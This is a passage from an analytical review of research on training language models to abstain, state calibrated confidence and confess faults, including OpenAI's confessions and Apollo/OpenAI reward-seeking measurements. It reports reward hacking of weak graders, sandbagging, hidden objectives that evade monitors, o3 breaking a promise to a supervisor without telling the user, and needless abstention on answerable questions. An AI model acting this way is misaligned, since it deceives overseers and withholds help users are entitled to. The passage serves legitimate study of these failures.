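It is less clear whether new benchmarks would lead developers to train differently. OpenAI's post says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by encouraging developers to build models that guess, because those models look better on leaderboards. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues offer no case in which a changed benchmark led to a changed model. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often than its predecessor and is slightly less accurate, while nearly all the benchmarks in the survey still gave no credit for abstaining. This suggests that benchmarks are not decisive and that a developer that cares about false claims can act before they change. A new scoring rule would matter more for developers who would otherwise lose publicity by being careful.

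### A scoreboard with a penalty

One widely watched scoreboard now penalises wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, drawn from academic and industry sources. Scores range from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This is the rule with a penalty of 1, under which a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

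At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's Claude models led mainly because they gave few wrong answers when they lacked the right one, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did more because of their accuracy. On accuracy alone, xAI's Grok 4 came first, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rankings had changed by the time GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best entrant, but different models still led on accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis then listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56%. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had 25%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so a model that abstained on everything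 would have a rate of zero. Its combined score would also be zero, so it could not win by abstaining. But a very knowledgeable model can still score well while guessing freely. If it had 57% accuracy and never abstained, it would get 43% of the questions wrong and score 14.

Artificial Analysis also includes this benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking that developers often quote. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of version 5.0 and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. The other 85% comes from tests of office work, coding, science and exam-style questions.

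Those weights penalize guessing more than they appear to. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 50 right and 25 wrong and abstaining on 25. If it replaces one abstention with a correct guess, its accuracy rises by a point and its non-hallucination rate falls from 50% to about 49%, for a net gain of roughly 0.05 points on the index. If the guess is wrong, the non-hallucination rate falls to 48% and the index drops by 0.10. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

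## Rewards that pay a model for abstaining, from 2025

A scoreboard with a penalty for wrong answers changes which model ranks highest. A developer can also put the penalty into the training reward, where it affects every answer the policy tries. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining now scores higher than making a mistake.

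### Three levels instead of two

Wei and colleagues use a version of GRPO that divides each answer's distance from its group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training encourages answers whose advantage is positive:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the policy tries four times to name the footbridge's designer. It gets the name right once, abstains once and gives a wrong name twice. A two-level reward gives 1 for the correct answer and −1 for each of the other three responses.

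| Answer | Two-level reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Training with two reward levels discourages the abstention and the mistakes equally. Adding a third level makes training encourage the abstention a little and discourage the mistakes more.

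The three-level reward favours abstaining only when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, because only then does an abstention score above the group's average. It therefore discourages abstaining on questions the policy usually gets right. Wei and colleagues say that every group with both an abstention and a correct answer discourages abstaining. The example above is an exception, but in their training run abstention did fall overall in such groups, and it rose in groups with no correct answer. Under the two-level reward, abstention quickly fell almost to zero.

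They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents. R-Tuning, one of the methods they compared, finds the questions that a model never gets right in 256 attempts, relabels them "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the labels.

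| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The model trained with two reward levels gave about 24 more answers per hundred questions than the one trained with three, but correct answers made up only about 16% of that difference. By abstaining more, the three-level model therefore mostly avoided wrong answers. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-level model was wrong nearly every time.

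The three-level reward worked less well on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Both models still gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. Without documents, Llama got 16% wrong and 8% right.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or +0.5 for an abstention. If abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$, so the thresholds are 25% and 75%, compared with 50% for the neutral reward. As the abstention reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their measure of success, like the neutral reward, counts an abstention as 0. If it counted as half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score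 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The right reward depends on how much a mistake harms the user, as Kalai and colleagues argued for benchmarks.

### What a model falls back on

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics problems, of which the original model got 83% right. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the problems and got 2% right, while the model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

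In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose that models answer questions outside their knowledge by falling back on a general response learned in training. A model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar training example because it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it can learn one response that does reasonably well across all of them.

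They tested the idea with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When they trained the model to give the correct answer to every question, including unfamiliar ones, it made up more answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", it abstained more instead. They trained a third model with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions had no relation to how familiar a question was. So which questions have the "I don't know" label matters more than how many do.

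Kang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for abstaining. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, a blind guess scored better than abstaining, and the model guessed more as the questions became less familiar. It abstained more on those questions when abstaining scored 0.

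A reward model also learns a default score for unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data are mostly correct answers, that default is high. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on answers sampled from the language model it was built from. The same claims are unfamiliar to both models, so they tend to be false in these answers, and the reward model learns to score them low.

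They used this reward model to train a policy to write biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The policy stated far fewer false facts than one trained with an ordinary reward model, and about as many true ones. This is useful evidence for requests like the footbridge one because the policy could leave out part of an answer. But the reward gives no points for saying what is missing, so a policy that gave the river and the year and ignored the other two questions would score as well as one that also said what it had left out.

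### How large a penalty a model can learn from

Mohamadi and colleagues found that stating a penalty in the prompt barely changed how leading models behaved, and they put the penalty into the reward instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same three levels but varies the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each of six penalties. The training set was 80,000 logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

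Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

Larger penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, then recovered to about 10%, but it kept abstaining on more than 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores 0. A better policy was possible, since the model trained at 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues marked it with a penalty of 20. Training probably got stuck because once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn that some of the puzzles were solvable.

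They repeated the experiment with a larger model on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table show their percentages after two different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | near 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34 | 60 | 35 |

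A penalty of 1 removed almost half the mistakes and one correct answer per hundred. A penalty of 10 removed another 25 correct answers but only 3.5 more mistakes, a trade that is worthwhile only if a mistake does serious harm.

A single model that adjusted to whatever penalty the user stated would be more practical. Kalai and colleagues had this behaviour in mind, and open-rubric tests are supposed to reward it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty in the prompt and in the reward together. It abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for one penalty each.

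Some of the abstentions also depended on chance. Re-asking the model trained with a penalty of 1 whenever it abstained raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. A second attempt at a puzzle may find a valid line of reasoning. But if a model doesn't know a fact, such as who designed a footbridge, asking again is more likely to produce a guess.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

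A fixed reward treats an abstention the same way whether the policy's other attempts nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed, except through the group's average. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the other attempts directly. If $n_c$ answers in a group are correct and $n_w$ are wrong, the success rate among the attempts is

$$\hat p = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, the average reward for an attempt is $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Pan and colleagues argue that abstaining should earn the opposite, $1 - 2\hat p$, which is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds.

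If this value went straight into the reward, the abstention in the footbridge group, where one attempt in three succeeded, would receive 1/3 instead of 0. That would raise the group's average and lower the advantage of the correct answer from 1.51 to 1.35. The policy would then learn less from its rare correct answers on hard questions, where they are most useful. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary three-level reward, and abstention hardly improved.

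TIAR instead calculates the advantages from the ordinary rewards, then adds $1 - 2\hat p$ only to the abstention's advantage. In the example, this raises that advantage from 0.30 to 0.63.

The improvement is small. Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench using an F1 score, which falls both when a model fails to abstain and when it abstains unnecessarily. TIAR beat the ordinary three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. They trained each model only once, and one result suggests that chance could matter a good deal: the full adjustment worked well and half of it was competitive, but 30% of it made both abstention and accuracy collapse, which they attribute to unstable training. The same small Llama model also judged answers during training and in the final test, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score better in both.

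### Paying for honest confidence

When a model abstains, it leaves out partial information that a user might want, such as a one-in-four chance that the county engineer designed the bridge. Another group of methods therefore has the model give both an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and rewards it for stating the confidence accurately.

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who states 0.9 scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and lower scores are better. According to Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Damani and colleagues were the first to use reinforcement learning successfully to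 teach a model to reason and to state calibrated confidence at the same time. Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

$$f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{if right},\qquad g(c) = -c^2 \quad\text{if wrong}.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$. This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

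The second property is easy to lose. With the Brier score alone, a model that states its true confidence $p$ earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0 whether it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. It can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately bad answer and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. It can also happen when a correct answer earns a point but the Brier score counts double. The table gives the expected rewards for three footbridge answers when the model states its true confidence. A deliberately bad answer with a stated confidence of 0 always earns 0.

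| Reward | Designer (25% sure) | Spans (60% sure) | River (95% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Under the first reward, abstaining scores higher than answering on every question, even the one about the river. Under the third, abstaining scores higher whenever the model is less than 50% sure of its answer.

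Tan and colleagues found that models rewarded with a Brier score can learn to give up on questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of questions, and using the Brier score alone as the reward brought accuracy close to zero on all of them. The doubled Brier score had no clear effect on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set it brought accuracy from roughly 40–50% to almost nothing. On questions with some of the source documents removed, accuracy was 63% on the easy ones and 21% on the hard ones with a reward for correctness only, and the doubled Brier score lowered these to 53% and 10%. The model had learned to give up where it was least likely to be right, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

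The single Brier score resisted this gaming and produced accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward, with much better calibration. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards have this property, but training with one reward that met their conditions still cut accuracy on the easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

"Unknown", with a confidence of 0, also may not be a bad answer when the documents really are missing. The reward counts it as wrong because an answer exists. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should speculate with low confidence or say confidently that it lacks the information, though either would be honest in the footbridge case.

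Another way to get abstention is to hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in the style of RLCR with their own models, which were trained directly to abstain, on mathematics. Both approaches did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain scored higher when there was a penalty, especially a large one.

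### When avoiding an answer costs nothing

A model can also avoid answering without admitting that it doesn't know. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy score that rewarded the number of citations, the number of legal terms, and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The model had instructions to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the score did not depend on whether it did.

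After training, the share of responses with a usable answer on 320 test questions fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The responses were almost twice as long as before and contained about ten times as many citations. The trained model answered roughly 35 questions and got 66% of them right, compared with 56% of those it answered before training. Sahoo and Shenk treat this as weak evidence that the model could still reason about the law. On a smaller set of 84 questions, which they used to monitor training, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five.

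They also offer a proof that refusing to commit is the best response to such a score. It assumes that the citations, legal terms and length of a response do not depend on whether it contains an answer. If $\pi^\dagger$ is a policy that never commits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[r_{\text{proxy}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{proxy}}]$$

for any policy $\pi$ with the same average features, and $\pi^\dagger$ scores strictly higher than a policy that sometimes gives a brief answer with few of the rewarded features.

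The first part proves only that the score gives the model no reason to answer. The score depends only on those features, so two policies with the same averages earn the same reward, and a long response that ends in a clear answer does as well as one that doesn't. This doesn't explain why a model would prefer not to answer. In this experiment, that preference probably came from the length limit. The score rose with length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. Responses grew until they reached the limit, so the cutoff could remove the answer, which was supposed to come last.

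Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just ran out of room. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this. Either way, the response is the opposite of a sparse honest answer, because it looks like a thorough legal opinion but lacks the one thing the user asked for, with no mention that it's missing. Rewarding correctness would encourage the model to answer, though they estimate the reward would need to be worth at least 2 points for a short correct answer to compete with a long evasive one. They also suggest asking the model to put its answer first.

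### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes abstain because the prompt makes it easy. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems and had them decide whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to multiple-choice questions that already had four answers made little difference.

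They then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of these right, where guessing would have got 50%. If the models either solved a problem or guessed at random, they could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest, so many of the abstentions did reflect real uncertainty. A model with a 66% chance of being right should still answer if the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, but should abstain if it is 3 points.

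Two other results are harder to defend as good judgment. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. In 40.6% of abstentions, a separate program judged that the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion. The program makes mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain, but some models evidently worked out the answer and still abstained.

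When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the problem had no determinable answer. That was false for every problem in the test, so an abstention can also be an ungrounded claim. For example, a model that can't name a bridge's designer could answer "I don't know who designed the bridge" or "nobody knows who designed the bridge," which is a claim about the world rather than about the model. A reward that accepts either answer as an abstention gives the model no incentive to choose the true one.

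Ling and colleagues found that the tendency appears with instruction tuning, when developers train a model to follow requests, and is weaker in larger models. They did not train the models themselves, so their experiments do not show that abstention rewards caused the problem. But the experiments do show why a higher abstention rate is poor evidence of honesty unless a test also counts the questions the model could have answered.

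### Rewarding abstention only when the answer is missing

One way to discourage needless abstention is to decide in advance when a model should abstain. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that contains the answer. For each question, they built some sets of documents with the passage among nine irrelevant ones, and others without it. Four language models answered from each set, and another model labelled the answers.

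These labels determined which of two answers a reward model should prefer. If the passage was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempt to answer. If it was present, an attempt ranked above an abstention, and Franzone and colleagues ranked two attempts by whether the documents supported them, then by correctness, then by completeness. A reward model trained this way should give no general bonus for saying "I don't know".

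Training on the legal comparisons alone barely helped Ministral-8B, one of the models Franzone and colleagues trained. It picked the preferred answer in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% after. This was partly because abstentions are usually much shorter than answers, so the model could learn to judge by length instead of by the documents. Its accuracy rose to 84.9% after the researchers rewrote the rejected answers and the refusals to match the length of good answers and added comparisons from outside the law. Its accuracy on questions about American housing law also rose, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had chosen "Yes" for almost every one of those questions.

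Franzone and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a policy, so nobody yet knows whether a policy would learn to abstain at the right times or find a new feature to exploit. The labels also came from language models, and no lawyers checked them.

The ranking itself rewards guessing when the passage is present, because any attempt beats an abstention, even a wrong attempt that the documents contradict. A policy that can't find or understand the passage would therefore rank higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining. The labels also treat each response as either an attempt or an abstention. If the documents gave the footbridge's river and opening year but not its designer or number of spans, the right response would give the first two and say that the other two are missing.

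## Scoring an honest report separately from the answer, from late 2025

Rewards for abstaining combine honesty and helpfulness in one score, so a developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid one mistake. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* proposed scoring honesty separately. It describes a version of the company's reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking that answers as usual and then, on request, writes a report on how well it followed its instructions. OpenAI calls this report a confession.

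### How a confession earns its score

1. The model answers the user, and the answer gets the usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer satisfied each of them, and adds anything it was unsure about.
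4. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. Training applies this score only to the report. Whatever the model admits, the answer keeps the reward it already earned.

An honest report on the complete-looking footbridge answer would identify the designer and the number of spans as guesses stated as facts. The report would score well, but the answer's score would stay the same, so training would still reward inventing an engineer. A user who saw only the answer would still take the guesses as facts. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

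The method depends on the developer never deducting points from an answer during training because its confession admits a fault. If an honest admission adds 0.3 points to the report's expected score but lowers the answer's score by a whole point, the model scores higher by denying the fault. Once the model is in use, the developer can still act on a confession, for example by withholding the answer.

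### Why the truth might be the easiest thing to report

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that a model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its confessions. They argue that an honest confession can still score higher than a false one. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a program that only appears to work. Cheating then gives the answer a higher expected score. If falsely denying the cheating in the confession would also fool the grader half the time, admitting it scores higher on average as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time. The grader should be able to do so, because the model can point to the line where it cheated and the grader has to check only that line.

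If the grader accepts an honest admission with probability $q$ and a false denial with probability $f$, honesty pays whenever

$$q > f.$$

The difficulty of the original problem affects neither number directly.

OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. One request asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly every failure. OpenAI did not repeat this experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

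Word counts are also a favourable case because the model can recount the words in its sentences while writing the report, and even a weak grader can confirm a mistake once it has been pointed out. If the model admits in its report that it guessed the footbridge's designer, the grader has no similar way to confirm this. A grader who doesn't know the designer might accept "the name is correct" and "the name was a guess" equally often, in which case $q = f$ and the reward doesn't encourage honesty. Asking the model for the name repeatedly, as suggested earlier, would give the grader something to check.

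The inequality can even favour leaving a shortcut out of the report. Suppose a grader notices a subtle shortcut only 2% of the time, but rejects an honest report of it 10% of the time because it misunderstands the explanation. A report that omits the shortcut is then accepted 98% of the time and an honest one 90%, so the model learns to report minor faults and omit the serious one. A developer could give the grader more time to check, or penalise the omissions it catches. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be more than four times the reward for an accepted report before honesty scored higher on average.

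The grader does not need an answer key, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on special tests of honesty. OpenAI says this works because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. An invented name is an exception, because the model can deny that it guessed without making up an elaborate story.

### How often GPT-5 Thinking confessed

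OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training and were meant to provoke scheming, test hacking, broken instructions and hallucinations. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all runs, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model failed to comply. It would be about 9% if the model failed in half the runs, and 44% if it failed in one run in ten. Confessions also remained effective when the model answered without written reasoning.

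GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training. Barak and colleagues compared its confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the behaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

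The results were worse on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model was told that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. But the researchers found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions either, so the training may have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. The tests gave the model a reason to misbehave in its answers but not to lie about it afterwards, so they provide little evidence about a model with a reason to lie in its report. Concealment does occur in other settings.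 Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly left instructions during training for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes.

For the footbridge, confusion is probably the bigger problem, because a model can't report a guess that it doesn't recognise as one. Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports of how they would behave in a described situation with how they did behave, and found a correlation of 0.04. The correlation was 0.16 when models were asked how AI assistants in general would behave. A confession should be easier, because the model can refer to its finished answer.

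Models also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to invent citations, falsely confessed on 8 of 40 questions about inventing them. Two Qwen models did so on one question each. A confession grader that accepted every admission would encourage false confessions. The model could then label every item in the footbridge answer a guess, including the river, and readers couldn't use the report to tell which items to trust.

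A fixed report format may also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program the model's written reasoning, its confession, or both, and measured how well the program detected influences such as a hint in the prompt. The program often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers consider the comparison preliminary and suggest that tests of reward hacking would suit confessions better.

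### A replication with a small model

An independent replication of the word-count experiment used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The prompt asked for five sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words, and a 4-billion-parameter model graded the answers. Qwen3-8B did not discover the trick with the brackets on its own, so the prompt told it to write the number of words after each sentence. It usually wrote the requested number, whether or not that was the true count. Over 100 training steps, the rate at which it did this fell only from 95% to 81%, and the share of answers that met all the word counts rose only from 5% to 10%, but its confessions became more truthful.

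This does not test whether honesty survives a weak confession grader, because a program that counted the words scored the confessions, and the model could not fool it. The replication did test confessions under pressure, and they remained honest when a system message described a reviewer who liked confident answers and when it warned that failed answers would count against the model. But when the message ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures.

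The replication also supports the explanation that confusion causes most false reports. Models without confession training made far fewer false claims of compliance when the prompt told them to number every word before writing the report. Larger models were more likely to count without being told. The false claims came mostly from models failing to check their work, and checking was enough to correct the report. A model that has invented a designer can't check its answer this way unless it can look him up or recognise that it is unsure.

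### From admitting mistakes to admitting hidden goals

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to report on itself by imitating example conversations. The examples used 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The training covered both the answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to give false answers and then admit them.

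They then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a secret objective that its instructions told it not to reveal. In one, it taught a user about a new topic while trying to get a suspicious link to them. Afterwards, they asked it to choose between two statements, one of which admitted to hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and when it had no hidden goals, it admitted to some in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to tell did not reduce this share.

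As with confessions, the training changed only what the model reported. The model still completed its hidden objectives, and went undetected by a monitoring program, about as often as before.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to admit false answers they had inserted into the conversation, without also training it to produce such answers itself. They then built a training set from very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. When they trained the model to call that answer false, which was correct but went against its apparent belief, the effect on hidden objectives largely vanished. Training it to call the wrong answer true restored much of the effect.

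A developer who scores reports against an answer key could undermine the honesty the reports are meant to teach. If the model believes a guidebook's misprint about the year a footbridge opened, it will honestly affirm that year in its report, and the developer will mark the report wrong.

Part of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less obedient to developers. Revealing the secret objective meant ignoring the developer's instructions, and training lowered the rate at which the model followed such instructions over a conflicting user request from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but was not the main cause. The objectives were also given in the prompt, and a model may be less able to describe a goal it acquired in training.

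This method and confessions both train the weights that produce the answers, so teaching the model to report honestly could also change how well it answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are inactive while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the weights, because a model writing a confession can draw on the internal state that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, but they have not yet measured how much this helps. Li and colleagues did have their trained model report on transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. It detected hidden objectives slightly less well, recovered fewer details and became vulnerable to the cover stories.

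It is also uncertain whether a separate report works better than general training in honesty. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested methods on a range of models that lie. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. They also tried to create a marked part of the output where the model would always be honest, but this did no better than training the assistant to be more honest in its ordinary replies.

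### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model might write an honest confession because it has learned to be honest, or because it has learned that this grader rewards honesty, and the reports would look the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish these two cases. It defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

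The method changes that belief and tests whether the behaviour changes too. Two copies of a model are fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

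Including the leadership matters because of what happened in earlier trials. When the documents described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it, and a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please any of them. If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour $b$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the developer, the measure is

$$R(G \text{ wants } b,\ D \text{ does not}) - R(D \text{ wants } b,\ G \text{ does not}).$$

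A large positive value means that the model follows the grader over the developer. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but for the user-pleasing model it failed on three of four tests that set users against the grader.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keeps the promise or breaks it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

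| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore changed the rate little, even though they also described a leadership that insists on honesty. The rate changed much more when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model recalled the leadership's view of broken promises, reasoned that the grader probably ran tests on the code, and broke its promise without telling the user.

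A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. On harmless matters of coding style, the model's preference for the grader's side also grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that the later version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none could account for the results.

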